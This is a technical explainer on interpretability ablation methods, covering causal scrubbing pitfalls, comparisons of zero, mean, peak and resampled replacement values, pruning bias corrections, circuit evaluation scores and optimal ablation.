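H(x, z) = H(y, z) + H(x) − H(y) − I(x; z | y)

Here H is entropy, and I(x; z | y) measures how much information x and z share once y is known. The constraint fixes H(x) and H(y), and the previous step already maximized H(y, z). The only remaining term is I(x; z | y), which can't be negative. Scrubbing makes it zero because it samples x to agree with y, without regard to z.

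The constraint applies to values in the explanation, such as "exceeds 3", and not to the network's activations. Suppose that in the data a large first number always comes with a large second number. Scrubbing would still combine A's activation for a 9 with B's activation for a 4, since both numbers exceed 3. The theorem guarantees that scrubbing destroys every correlation the explanation leaves out, including any that keep the network's internal states ordinary, so the network may end up in an unnatural state. A low score could mean that the explanation missed part of the computation, or only that it missed a correlation of this kind.

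### Wrong explanations with perfect scores

*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* tests the method on small hand-built graphs whose correct explanations are known in advance. One graph added four digits in a fixed order, and the hypotheses were the 24 possible orders. The method worked well on this graph. After scrubbing, the squared error was zero for the correct order and for the order that swapped only the first two digits, and it grew as more steps were wrong. Shuffling the labels gave a squared error of 68.2.

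That graph made no mistakes. The trouble came with graphs that did. In one, the task is to add up a list of numbers whose last entry is always 1 or −1, and the graph returns the correct sum plus 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the graph ignores the last entry. Scrubbing therefore replaces that entry at random:

- Half the time the new entry equals the old one, and the error stays at 2.
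- A quarter of the time −1 replaces 1, which cancels the mistake and gives an error of 0.
- A quarter of the time 1 replaces −1, which gives an error of 4.

The average is still 2, against 6 for shuffled labels, so the false hypothesis recovers 100 per cent of the loss. The post calls this *cancellation*. Here the effects on different inputs cancel, whereas the previous section described components that cancel each other. The problem isn't specific to resampling, because using the mean fails in the same way. Setting the last entry to its mean of zero gives errors of 1 and 3 equally often, which again average 2.

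A second example uses two bits. The label is 1 if the bits differ, the graph returns the first bit, and the false hypothesis is that it returns the second. The graph's average error is 0.5, and after 10,000 resamplings the scrubbed error was 0.51. The post counts this as full recovery. But shuffled labels also give an error of 0.5, so the formula for loss recovered divides by zero. The example with the sums is more convincing.

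Looking at individual inputs exposes both failures. In the sums example, the average loss doesn't change, but the loss on a given input changes by 1 on average. One commenter on *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* suggested comparing the scrubbed model's outputs with the original model's, as KL divergence does. A member of the Redwood team objected that an explanation would then have to reproduce random interference inside the network, which doesn't help predict whether the mechanism will work on new data. He suggested judging a hypothesis by the permitted swaps that make it look worst instead of by all of them together.

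Swaps can also add information that the network never had. In an example from the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a model must guess a bit that it can't compute. On easy questions it guesses, scoring 2 points if right and −1 if wrong. On hard questions a right answer scores 10 and a wrong one −20, so it answers "I don't know" for 0 points. Its average score is 0.25. The false hypothesis is that the model's output represents its guess on easy questions and the *correct* answer on hard ones. For each hard question, scrubbing therefore swaps in the model's output from an input with the same value under this hypothesis. Half of these inputs are easy questions on which the model's guess matches the hard question's correct answer. The hard questions now score 5 points on average, and the overall average rises to about 2.6. Plain resampling can't add this information, because it picks the donor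 at random, without regard to the right answer.

### Whether the mean is only an approximation

Some researchers think the only reason to use mean ablation is to approximate resampling with less compute. In their view, both methods try to estimate the network's average behaviour over all possible donors. Others reply that the two take the same compute per run, since both overwrite activations, and that a single donor pushes the model towards that donor's answer. Averaging over many donors evens out that push but takes many runs. Mean ablation needs only one run, but in a nonlinear network its result may be quite different from the average over many donors.

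The measured damage also depends on whether a researcher averages outputs or losses. Suppose the earlier classifier, which relies on one component to tell two inputs apart, gives its chosen label a probability of 99 per cent instead of 100. If the inputs are equally common, a random donor makes it wrong half the time. Averaging its predicted probabilities over donors gives each label 50 per cent, for a loss of 0.69. Averaging its losses, as causal scrubbing does, gives 2.31, because confident mistakes incur a large loss. A mean ablation that exactly reproduced the average prediction would therefore look much less damaging than resampling. When the two methods give different losses for the same components, the difference may come from this penalty on confident errors rather than from either method moving the network off-distribution.

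## Removing attention neurons at random, from 10 to 100 per cent

In example A, displacement grew faster with zero ablation than with mean ablation as the ablated set grew. In 2024, Pochinkov and colleagues compared replacement values in real models by ablating randomly chosen neurons in steps of 10 per cent until none were left.

The team tested two models that predict the next token, OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B; RoBERTa Large, which fills in masked words; and a vision transformer that sorts images into 1,000 classes. The neurons were entries in the vector that an attention head computes just before a final matrix writes its output to the residual stream. The team left the MLP blocks intact, so once every attention neuron has a constant value, OPT and Mistral can still process the current token but can't use earlier ones. At each step the team measured loss and accuracy on 100,000 tokens of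 general text or 1,000 images, and repeated the process with three random selections of neurons.

### A default value for each neuron

Pochinkov and colleagues suppose that a neuron has a default activation when the input contains none of the features it responds to. Replacing the neuron's output then removes information and adds noise that grows with the distance between the replacement value and the default. Every constant removes the same information, so the best constant adds the least noise. This is close to Li and Janson's distinction between deletion and spoofing, with the added guess that spoofing is smallest at the default value.

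*Peak ablation* replaces a neuron's activation with its most common value, estimated by sorting the neuron's activations into narrow bins and taking the midpoint of the fullest bin. Most of the attention neurons have activations centred near zero, so for them this hardly differs from using the mean or zero. The exceptions include a RoBERTa neuron whose activations have two peaks, neither at zero. The mean of such a neuron can fall between the peaks, at a value the neuron rarely takes.

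Peak values, like resampled ones, can form a combination that no input produces. Suppose exactly one of three neurons fires on each input, and each fires equally often. Each neuron is silent on two thirds of inputs, so its peak value is zero, but the three are never all silent on the same input.

### The loss curve for Mistral

The intact Mistral model had a cross-entropy loss of 1.89.

| Replacement value | Loss at 50% removed | Increase | Loss at 90% removed | Increase |
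|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 2.35 | 0.46 | 6.45 | 4.56 |
| Mean | 2.43 | 0.54 | 6.87 | 4.98 |
| Zero | 2.49 | 0.60 | 6.75 | 4.86 |
| Resampled from random characters | 4.52 | 2.63 | 12.71 | 10.82 |
| Resampled from random tokens | 4.71 | 2.82 | 7.25 | 5.36 |
| Resampled from generated text | 5.88 | 3.99 | 10.80 | 8.91 |

Under mean ablation, removing 90 per cent of the neurons did nine times as much damage as removing 50 per cent, although it removed only 1.8 times as many neurons. By the earlier formulas, removing 1.8 times as many randomly chosen neurons multiplies the expected squared displacement of their summed output by 1.8 if the outputs are independent, and by at most 3.2 if they all rise and fall together. The rest of the increase must come from how the network responds, perhaps because it has lost the last neurons carrying some piece of information.

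The relative gap between the constants narrowed as more neurons were removed. In Mistral, with 50 per cent removed, the worst constant (zero) raised the loss by 30 per cent more than the peak did. With 90 per cent removed, the worst constant (the mean) raised it by only 9 per cent more. For OPT, the figures were 38 and 14 per cent. Mistral's absolute gap, however, tripled from 0.14 to 0.42.

Because the constants differ only in the noise they add, at least 0.14 of the 0.60 loss under zero ablation at 50 per cent was avoidable. The avoidable part may be much larger, because all three constants could cause some of the same spoofing. This is the reason for fitting the constants instead, which a later section covers. The ranking of the constants is also uncertain, because Mistral's losses at 50 per cent varied by 0.06 to 0.08 between random selections of neurons, about as much as they differed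 between neighbouring constants in the ranking.

### Why resampling did so badly

At 50 per cent, resampling raised Mistral's loss by six to nine times as much as peak ablation did. This is weak evidence against resampling as done in causal scrubbing, because the donors were random characters, random tokens or text that OPT had generated, rather than inputs from the dataset under study. Random strings are unlike ordinary text, so the activations they produce may already be off-distribution. Generated text is more natural, but half the attention neurons then have activations from one passage and half from another. Generated text was the most harmful donor for Mistral at 50 per cent and the least harmful for OPT, so the results don't show which problem matters more.

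Cross-entropy's heavy penalty for confident mistakes explains only part of the gap. Accuracy has no such penalty, yet Mistral's accuracy still fell from 60 per cent to between 18 and 27 per cent under resampling, compared with 48 to 51 per cent when the neurons were set to constants.

With 90 per cent of attention neurons ablated, lost information cannot explain all the damage. Mistral has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a model with no information about the text could give each token the same probability and have a loss of ln 32,000, or 10.4. Resampling from random characters gave a loss of 12.7, so the ablated model was putting too much probability on wrong tokens.

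### Where the order changes

For RoBERTa, the peak gave the lowest loss at 50 per cent, 5.00, against 5.19 for the mean and 5.33 for zero. At 90 per cent the order of these three reversed, with losses of 12.99 for zero, 13.31 for the mean and 13.53 for the peak. Random tokens gave a lower loss than any of them, 11.32, though zeros gave the highest accuracy, 11.2 per cent against 7.6 for random tokens. But a model that assigned equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of about 50,000 would have a loss of 10.8. Every replacement did worse than that at 90 per cent, so the ranking there is weak evidence of which value is closest to normal operation.

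In the vision transformer, the three constants were indistinguishable at 50 per cent. Their losses ranged from 2.46 to 2.52, a smaller difference than the spread between random selections of neurons. Resampling from random pixels gave a loss of 3.22. At 90 per cent, all four losses were slightly above 6.9, the loss from guessing uniformly over 1,000 classes, and accuracy was at most 0.5 per cent, so almost no performance remained to compare.

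Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the model, though peak ablation most often does best. The results are harder to apply to circuit research, because removing neurons at random damages every function of the network a little, whereas removing everything outside a circuit leaves components that supposedly work together. An average over general text can also hide a complete failure at one task.

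In a comparison closer to circuit research, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the components that its method had identified as important for a prediction and replaced everything else. The prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases with zeros and 3 per cent with resampling. When the paper replaced the identified components instead, the choice of value changed the result by only seven points, so the choice mattered far more for the large ablated set than for the small one. Some of the other components lower the predicted token's logit, and zeroing them can raise it above its value in the intact model, so the better result for zeros doesn't mean they kept the model closer to normal.

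### Curves from newer and larger models

In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) zeroed growing numbers of whole attention heads in 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to continue patterns such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the answer is "risk". Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, began at 71.5 per cent accuracy. Removing 800 heads at random (15.6 per cent) lowered its median accuracy across five random removal orders to below 50 per cent.

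That is a larger relative drop than Mistral's drop from 60 to 48 per cent when half its attention neurons were set to zero. The tasks differ, since completing a pattern depends entirely on earlier tokens, while predicting ordinary text often doesn't. The kind of removal differs too, because deleting scattered neurons leaves most heads with part of their output.

The choice of heads mattered more than their number. When Pinier and colleagues removed the heads with the largest estimated effect on the right answer, removing 125 pushed accuracy below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among the four options, and removing 800 reduced it to zero. Removing 800 heads that tend to attend to the odd one out in a sequence left accuracy at 63.5 per cent. A curve of damage against share removed therefore depends as much on how the components were chosen as on the model. These experiments used only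 zeros as the replacement value, so they can't show how much of the damage came from that choice.

Deleting individual weights is far more destructive than removing attention neurons. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) reports that deleting 30 per cent of the weights at random raised Mistral-7B's perplexity from about 4.4 to 41,554. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so this is a loss of 10.6. Zeroing half the attention neurons gave a perplexity of about 12, though on different text. A neuron typically has thousands of incoming weights, so deleting weights at random disturbs nearly every neuron in the affected layers.

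### Pruning that keeps the mean

Engineers also remove components to make models smaller and faster. *Structured pruning* deletes whole neurons or heads, which is equivalent to a permanent zero ablation. Some methods then add a *bias correction*, a constant equal to the average contribution of the deleted components. If a deleted neuron had an average activation of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 2, the correction adds 1 to the next layer's bias. The result is exactly a mean ablation, and it takes almost no extra compute to run.

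An, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, used this correction in their FLAP method and found that it helped more when they pruned more of the model. Kara laouar, Bouyahiaoui and Boutorh (2026), in *TriSP*, repeated FLAP on LLaMA-2-7B with and without the correction. The intact model's perplexity was 5.47. The last three columns show their figures converted to increases in loss.

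| Share pruned | Perplexity, zeros | Perplexity, means | Loss increase, zeros | Loss increase, means | Damage avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.52 | 7.11 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 18% |
| 30% | 9.87 | 8.61 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 23% |
| 50% | 29.43 | 16.03 | 1.68 | 1.08 | 36% |

When 50 per cent of the attention neurons were removed, more than a third of the damage from setting them to zero therefore came from the replacement value. The relative gap here widened as more neurons were removed, as example A would suggest, whereas Mistral's narrowed.

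One likely reason is how FLAP chooses what to delete. It scores each unit by the variance of its activation times the squared length of its outgoing weights, which is the unit's own contribution to V in the earlier formula. Replacing a low-scoring unit with its mean does little damage, but that mean may be large, so replacing the unit with zero can do a lot of damage. Kara laouar and colleagues instead propose a score that includes the average squared activation, which makes units with large means less likely to be removed. With that selection, the correction avoided 26, 23 and 27 per cent of the damage to another model, Vicuna-7B, at 30, 40 and 50 per cent pruning. With FLAP's selection, the share of damage avoided in Vicuna rose from 15 per cent at 20 per cent pruning to 29 per cent at 50 per cent pruning.

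Pochinkov and colleagues found that replacing attention neurons with zeros or with their means gave similar results in their vision transformer, but this may not hold for MLP neurons. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) likewise reports that a mean correction for attention neurons didn't work well in early tests on language models. MLP neurons pass through an activation function that lets positive values through and suppresses negative ones, so their averages are often well away from zero. Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025), in *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, removed the half of the MLP neurons with the lowest variance from DeiT-Base, a vision transformer with 81.7 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 26.0 per cent when they replaced the neurons with zeros, but only to 66.4 per cent when they used means.

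Removing the neurons with the lowest variance also keeps the displacement small. In DeiT-Base, the lowest-variance 60 per cent or so of MLP neurons account for only 10 per cent of the total variance, whereas a random 60 per cent would account for about 60 per cent.

### What a constant cannot repair

*CORP* (2026) derives how much of a pruned layer's error a correction can remove. In the notation used earlier, the expected squared error under zeros is V + |M|², and V splits further:

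error under zeros = |M|² + variance predictable from the retained units + unpredictable variance

A bias correction removes only |M|². A correction that also adjusts the retained units' weights can remove the variance that is predictable from those units, because they carry some of the same information as the removed units.

Yu, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *COEC*, compared FLAP's constant with a method of this second kind, which rotates and rescales the retained weights. They tested six Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The constant gave lower perplexity in five of the six at both 10 and 20 per cent pruning, but adjusting the weights gave lower perplexity in all six at 30 per cent. The gap at 30 per cent was largest for Llama-3.1-8B (11.89 with the constant, 10.86 with adjusted weights) and smallest for Qwen2.5-72B (5.29 and 5.25). Yu and colleagues' explanation is that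 a constant corrects for the small average shift caused by mild pruning, but not for the errors that vary with the input and dominate at heavier pruning.

Recovering the predictable part has no downside for someone who wants a working model, but it is unsuitable for measuring what a component contributes. The correction changes with the input, so it restores some of the information that the ablation was meant to remove.

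Removing parts of many layers at once also makes averages from the intact model a less reliable guide to the pruned one, because changes in early layers alter the inputs to later ones. *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026) therefore recalibrates repeatedly during pruning instead of deleting everything in one step. A mean ablation across many layers normally uses the intact model's averages throughout.

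## One circuit, many scores: the indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues reported that their 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small retains 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name when every other head is ablated. Two years later, Miller and colleagues repeated the test on the same circuit, changing one detail of the method at a time, and got scores ranging from below zero to above 100 per cent.

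### Where the 87 per cent comes from

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They used *path patching*, which resamples what a head sends along one route and leaves its other routes unchanged. The replacement values came from running the model on the same sentence with three unrelated names. They first patched each head's direct route to the logits. This revealed the three name movers and two "negative name movers", which lower the right name's logit. They then looked for heads that affect where the name movers attend, and found four that steer attention away from the repeated name. Working back one more step, they found the heads that detect the repetition.

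For the final test, they switched from resampling single routes to mean-ablating whole heads. They kept each circuit head only at the token positions where the circuit uses it, and set all other head outputs to their means over the three-name prompts. The average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, which is 87 per cent of the original.

More than one circuit can score well on this measure. A smaller circuit without the negative or backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. Removing any subset of the circuit's heads from both the circuit and the full model should leave the two with similar logit differences. The circuit passed when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, but a greedy search found subsets whose removal left the logit differences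 up to 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the intact circuit's logit difference.

### Six choices and what they do to the score

Miller and colleagues list six choices that a researcher makes when testing a circuit:

- how finely to divide the network, for example into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate nodes (a component's whole output) or edges
- which replacement value to use
- whether the circuit includes a component at every token position or only at some
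- whether to put donor activations into a run on the original prompt, or original activations into a run on the donor
- whether to ablate the circuit or its complement

No two of the seven earlier studies compared had made the same six choices. Even tests that look equivalent can differ. When a researcher restores the circuit's original activations in a run on the donor prompt, the restored information can also reach the answer through connections outside the circuit. Ablating every edge outside the circuit in a run on the original prompt blocks those connections.

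Their score for each prompt is

logit difference recovered = (ablated model's logit difference / full model's logit difference) × 100%

A score above 100 per cent means that the ablated model gives the right name a larger advantage over the repeated name than the full model does. A negative score means that the ablated model ranks the repeated name above the right one.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
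|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% when the test respects the circuit's token positions |
| Resample from a three-name prompt instead of using the mean | Lower, though the difference was not statistically significant for edges |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more prompts | Higher |
| Average the prompts' percentages instead of their logit differences | Higher |
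| Test only prompts that repeat the first name instead of the second | Higher |

The same logit differences can give different overall scores, depending on whether we divide their averages or average the separate scores for each prompt. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 5 and 1 on two prompts, and the ablated model has 4 and 2. Both average 3, so dividing the averages gives 100 per cent. But the separate scores are 80 and 200 per cent, which average 140 per cent. A prompt on which the full model's logit difference is near zero can dominate the average of the separate scores. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the ablated model's is 2, the score for that prompt is 20,000 per cent. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent.

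Even without the outliers, the scores varied widely between prompts, with an interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches the model on average partly because overshoots on some prompts offset shortfalls on others. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

The mean activation over n prompts varies with the choice of prompts, with variance V/n. By the earlier formulas, the expected squared displacement is therefore V + V/n, ignoring any difference between the means of the two-name and three-name prompts. One prompt gives 2V, the same as resampling from a single donor, and a very large number gives approximately V. Wang and colleagues used about seven prompts per template, which gives about 1.14V. A mean over so few prompts still partly reflects their particular names, so using it is slightly like resample ablation,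 which also lowered the score.

### Heads and edges

A first-layer head in GPT-2 small feeds into 24 later components through the residual stream, counting each attention layer, each MLP block and the final logits as one component. Ablating the head changes the input to all 24. To ablate a single edge, a researcher subtracts the head's original contribution from one component's input and adds the replacement. The other 23 still receive the head's original output, although the change can reach them indirectly through the altered component.

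Ablating one edge therefore disturbs the network less than ablating one head. But ablating every edge outside the circuit disturbs it more than ablating every head outside the circuit. The head-level test leaves all connections between circuit heads intact, including those that aren't part of the proposed circuit, such as the connections from the previous-token heads to the name movers. The edge-level test replaces those connections too.

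It is odd, then, that the edge-level test gave the higher score. Perhaps some of the unclaimed connections make the right name less likely, for example by feeding the negative name movers. Normalisation may also contribute, because an ablation that reduces the norm of the residual stream amplifies what the circuit still writes. Repeating the test with the normalisation frozen would help separate these explanations. In either case, the edge-level average of close to 150 per cent is a worse match, much further from the full model's 100 per cent than 87 per cent is.

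Makou and colleagues found the opposite effect in a copying task, where a model receives a sequence of tokens followed by the start of the same sequence, and must continue it. They tested Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they kept only the edges common to circuits found on five sets of inputs, accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62. When they also kept every other outgoing edge of the same components, it rose to between 0.51 and 0.99. The extra edges helped in this task, so testing whole components made the circuit look more complete than it was.

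Edge ablation also creates an unnatural state. In an ordinary run, all later components read the same output from a head. In an edge ablation, one later component can receive the head's output for "John" while another receives its output for a name from a donor prompt.

### A program whose circuit is known

To test whether such differences matter for circuit discovery, Miller and colleagues used two tiny transformers made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a network's weights. One, described in the first section, outputs the proportion of x's so far. It has two layers with one head each, but the program doesn't use the first layer's head or the second layer's MLP block. The only possible edges connect the input, the first MLP block, the second layer's head and the output.

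Arthur Conmy and colleagues had earlier used these models to test three algorithms for finding circuits. They defined the correct circuit as the edges needed under zero ablation, including the edge from the input to the second layer's head, which supplies only token positions. That edge isn't needed under resample ablation, which the algorithms all used or approximated, so they were scored as partly wrong for leaving it out.

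Two of the algorithms also scored whole nodes, and the test then included every edge between two important nodes. Such a method can't leave out an unneeded edge between two important nodes. Miller and colleagues changed both algorithms to score edges and defined the correct circuit as the edges needed under resampling. All three algorithms then recovered it perfectly for both compiled models.

### Different questions or added damage

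Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone doesn't determine a best circuit, because the ablation partly defines the task. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, takes the same view of donors, arguing that if the donor replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than producing the right name.

This explains the compiled model completely, because we know from the program which information each ablation removes. It also explains much of the difference between heads and edges, and between all positions and specific ones, because each version tests a different claim about which connections the task needs. Miller and colleagues say that researchers should test a circuit as they specify it, so a circuit of edges at particular positions needs an edge-level test at those positions.

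The copying task of Makou and colleagues is a less obvious case. Their circuits had accuracies between 0.42 and 0.96 under resampling and between 0.14 and 0.68 under mean ablation. Under zero ablation, the models with 410 million or more parameters fell to near chance. Off-distribution damage may not explain all of this decline, because resampling removed less information than mean ablation. The donor differed from the original only in the last five tokens, where random tokens replaced the repeated ones. In this kind of transformer, activations don't depend on later tokens, so all activations before those positions were identical in the two runs, and resampling had no effect there. Mean ablation replaced activations at every position and so removed information about which token to copy. The circuit therefore had to perform more of the task without help from other components, and the results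 don't show how much of the remaining gap was damage.

By Li and Janson's reasoning, the difference between mean ablation and resampling in the name task must come from spoofing, because both replacements came from the same kind of three-name prompt and removed the same information about the original names. The effect of using too few prompts to estimate the mean also counts as spoofing, since a better estimate doesn't change what the ablation tests.

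Miller and colleagues report a clearer example of spoofing in Pythia-2.8B, where the task is to predict whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. Mean-ablating the whole model gave an accuracy of about 33 per cent, as expected from guessing. Resampling the whole model gave zero, because the donor athlete always played a different sport and so the replacement activations supplied a wrong answer. The proposed circuit also scored zero under resampling. Nothing was off-distribution in the fully resampled model, because it was in effect processing the donor prompt.

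### The worst prompts and the worst donors

An average can hide prompts on which a circuit fails completely. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such prompts in three published circuits. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 donors, ablated the edges outside the circuit, and measured the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's for all million pairs. They then repeated the test on another million pairs with more closely matched donors. In the name task, a matched donor has the same place and object as the original prompt and differs only in its names.

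| Circuit | Mean KL, any donor | Maximum | Mean KL, matched donor | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Completing Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Choosing a later year | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

At a KL divergence of 5.15, the circuit typically gives a token that the full model predicts only about 1/170 of the full model's probability. At 0.59, the fraction is a little over half. The choice of donor therefore affects the average far more than one would expect from the difference between 87 and 100 per cent.

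uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the unmatched donors on the ground that the published explanation of the circuit doesn't depend on the place or the object. That is a fair test of how the model chooses between two names, but KL divergence also covers every other word the model might predict. In the worst pair, the original sentence ends "Sean gave a basketball to" and the donor has a drink and a different place. The full model predicts "Tiffany", and the circuit predicts "them". The components outside the circuit may normally help to make a name likely at all, or the conflict between the two sentences may have disrupted the circuit. The divergence alone can't distinguish these.

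The failures with matched donors are harder to dismiss. In all ten of the worst examples that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list, the circuit confidently predicts the repeated name, the mistake it is supposed to prevent. In three of the ten, the donor sentence begins with that same name, so the replacement may have supplied evidence for it. The name doesn't appear in the other seven donors. Many of the worst prompts involve a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts.

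In the year task, a donor can produce a bad case that is weak evidence about the circuit. A typical prompt is "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", which the model should complete with a number above 94. The worst donors have years ending in 01, after which almost any number is possible. Using them as replacements therefore spreads probability over numbers that the original prompt rules out. Even so, the circuit and the full model had the same first choice in all ten of the worst cases.

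uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculate how many samples such a test needs. About 1,050 independent pairs are enough for an upper bound on the 99th percentile that holds with 95 per cent probability. Random sampling can't put a bound on the maximum, because a worse pair may always remain untested.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves such a bound for small image classifiers. The method connects two copies of the network. The first copy processes a donor image, and its activations replace those of the ablated components in the second copy, which processes the original image. A verification program then tries to prove that the circuit's output stays within a fixed distance of the full model's for every donor in a continuous range of images. Circuits found by zero ablation passed this check in 38 to 58 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset,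 and circuits found by mean ablation passed in 33 to 63 per cent. A search that ran the verification program at each step found circuits of about the same size that always passed.

Part of the failure rate may come from searching with one replacement value and testing with another, as in the compiled models. The proofs are also slow. For one set of photographs, the certified search took about 90 minutes per circuit, compared with a fraction of a second for the ordinary search. Current verifiers also can't handle large language models.

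### What circuit studies report now

Since 2025, many studies have replaced the simple percentage with a score that has two reference points. *MIB* defines it as

faithfulness = (circuit − fully ablated model) / (full model − fully ablated model)

where each term is a logit difference. The benchmark assigns a fixed donor to every prompt, so that different methods face the same task. It also measures circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, and reports two areas. The area under the curve of faithfulness against size rewards circuits that perform well. The area between the curve and 1 measures how far circuits are from the full model, and so penalises overshooting too. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that adopted this evaluation.

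For the name task in GPT-2 small, the circuits found by a standard search method scored 0.03 on the second area, where 0 is best, when the method used the benchmark's own donors. They scored 0.29 when it used means and 0.30 when it used fitted constants. Random circuits scored 0.75. *MIB* attributes the advantage of the donors partly to the evaluation using them too, so these numbers don't show that means and fitted constants are worse in general.

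The two reference points don't correct for off-distribution effects. If every replacement activation comes from one donor prompt, the fully ablated model is the same as the model running normally on that prompt. Both reference points are then normal runs, and only the circuit's run combines activations from two prompts. Any damage from combining them still raises or lowers the circuit's score.

The lower reference point also has to ablate the same components as the test. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) ablates only MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards when it tests a circuit, but in its fully ablated model, all the attention heads and MLP neurons are replaced with their means. A circuit with no neurons could therefore score well above zero, because the intact heads and early layers might preserve part of the answer.

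Mean ablation remains common, but researchers are more careful about where the means come from. The arithmetic study computes them at each token position from a separate set of problems. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) computes them from 500 examples in the dataset under study and leaves the most important token positions unablated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports completeness as well as faithfulness. To measure completeness, it ablates the circuit itself and checks whether the model does as badly as when everything is ablated.

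Some studies also repeat the test with a second replacement value. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) uses means for its main results and zeros as a check, and reports that faithfulness varied more with zeros. In Llama-3B, one set of heads scored highly when all other heads were zeroed, but removing that set did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. The paper's explanation is that other heads duplicate the set's function, or that zeroing them removed interference.

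Edge-level tests now commonly use matched donors. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) uses them to avoid confusing an edge's importance with the effect of an unfamiliar input. The method trains a small add-on to the model so that fewer edges can do the same task, and accepts each cut only if accuracy and general language performance hold up on separate data. For the name task, it reduced the circuit to 24 heads, 17 of which have roles in the published account. Without the extra training, a circuit of matching accuracy needed 61 heads, 36 of which had no documented role.

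## Optimal ablation: fitting the replacement values

Optimal ablation, the method that Li and Janson proposed, fits the replacement value instead of fixing it in advance.

### What the best replacement measures

Optimal ablation is designed to measure how well a model could perform a task, at best, without a given component. A lower loss against the full model's predictions means better performance. The rest of the model must stay unchanged, and the replacement value must not carry any information about the current input.

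The words "at best" are meant to minimize spoofing, which is the insertion of false or contradictory information. Every uninformative value deletes the same information about the input, so the value with the lowest loss does the least damage through spoofing. Spoofing covers more than off-distribution damage. A value that contradicts the retained components takes the network off-distribution, but a value can also make the model treat the input as a different, ordinary input, which need not take the network off-distribution.

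A *total ablation* uses a replacement value that is statistically independent of the input, such as zero, the mean or an independently drawn donor. A *partial ablation* uses a value that depends on the input, as counterfactual ablation does. Adding random noise to an activation is also partial, because some of the original signal survives.

### The formula and the proof

Let M(x) be the full model's prediction on input x, M(x, a) its prediction when the component's output is set to a, and L the loss. Define

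g(a) = average over inputs x of L(M(x, a), M(x))

*Optimal ablation* uses the constant a\* for which g(a) is smallest.

No total ablation can have a lower loss, and the proof is short. Suppose another method draws its replacement value A at random. The draw doesn't depend on the input, so the inputs that happen to receive a particular value a are a fair sample of all inputs, and their average loss is g(a). The method's overall loss is therefore the average of g(A) over all draws, and

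average of g(A) ≥ g(a\*)

because an average can't be below the minimum. Subtracting the full model's loss from both sides gives the same inequality for the ablation loss gap. Zeros and means are the special case in which A is always the same.

The proof also works for a set of components if a stands for a list of values, one per component. The values in a random draw can be correlated, so the result holds whether the components share a donor or have separate ones. It doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because a matched donor depends on the input and the inputs that receive a given value are therefore no longer a representative sample.

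To see what the best constant does, suppose one component alone determines the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". In this invented example, the difference is 6 on three quarters of inputs and −6 on the rest, so the full model is almost certain of its answer on every input.

| Replacement | Value written | Probability of "yes" | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1.09 | 75% | 0.55 |
| Zero | 0 | 50% | 0.68 |
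| Mean | 3 | 95% | 0.79 |
| Random donor | 6 or −6 | 99.8% or 0.2% | 2.24 |

The mean makes the model much too confident of "yes", and a random donor makes it confidently wrong on three inputs in eight. The optimal constant makes the model assign "yes" a probability equal to its frequency. No replacement chosen without knowing the input could do better, so in this example the optimal constant's entire gap of 0.55 is due to deletion. Spoofing accounts for the remaining 0.13 of the gap for zeros, 0.24 for means and 1.69 for donors.

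Real components may not have such a neutral value. Li and Janson acknowledge that if a component normally conveys strong and exact information, every possible value may indicate a particular input. For the component that encodes the day of the week as a point on a circle, there may be no value that later layers treat as "day unknown". In that case, the optimal gap still includes some spoofing.

### Fitting one constant

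There is no formula for a\* in a real network, so Li and Janson used gradient descent. They initialized the constant to the component's mean over the task's inputs. For each batch of prompts, they ran the network with the constant in place, calculated how the loss would change with each entry of the constant, and adjusted the entries to lower the loss. They kept the network's weights frozen.

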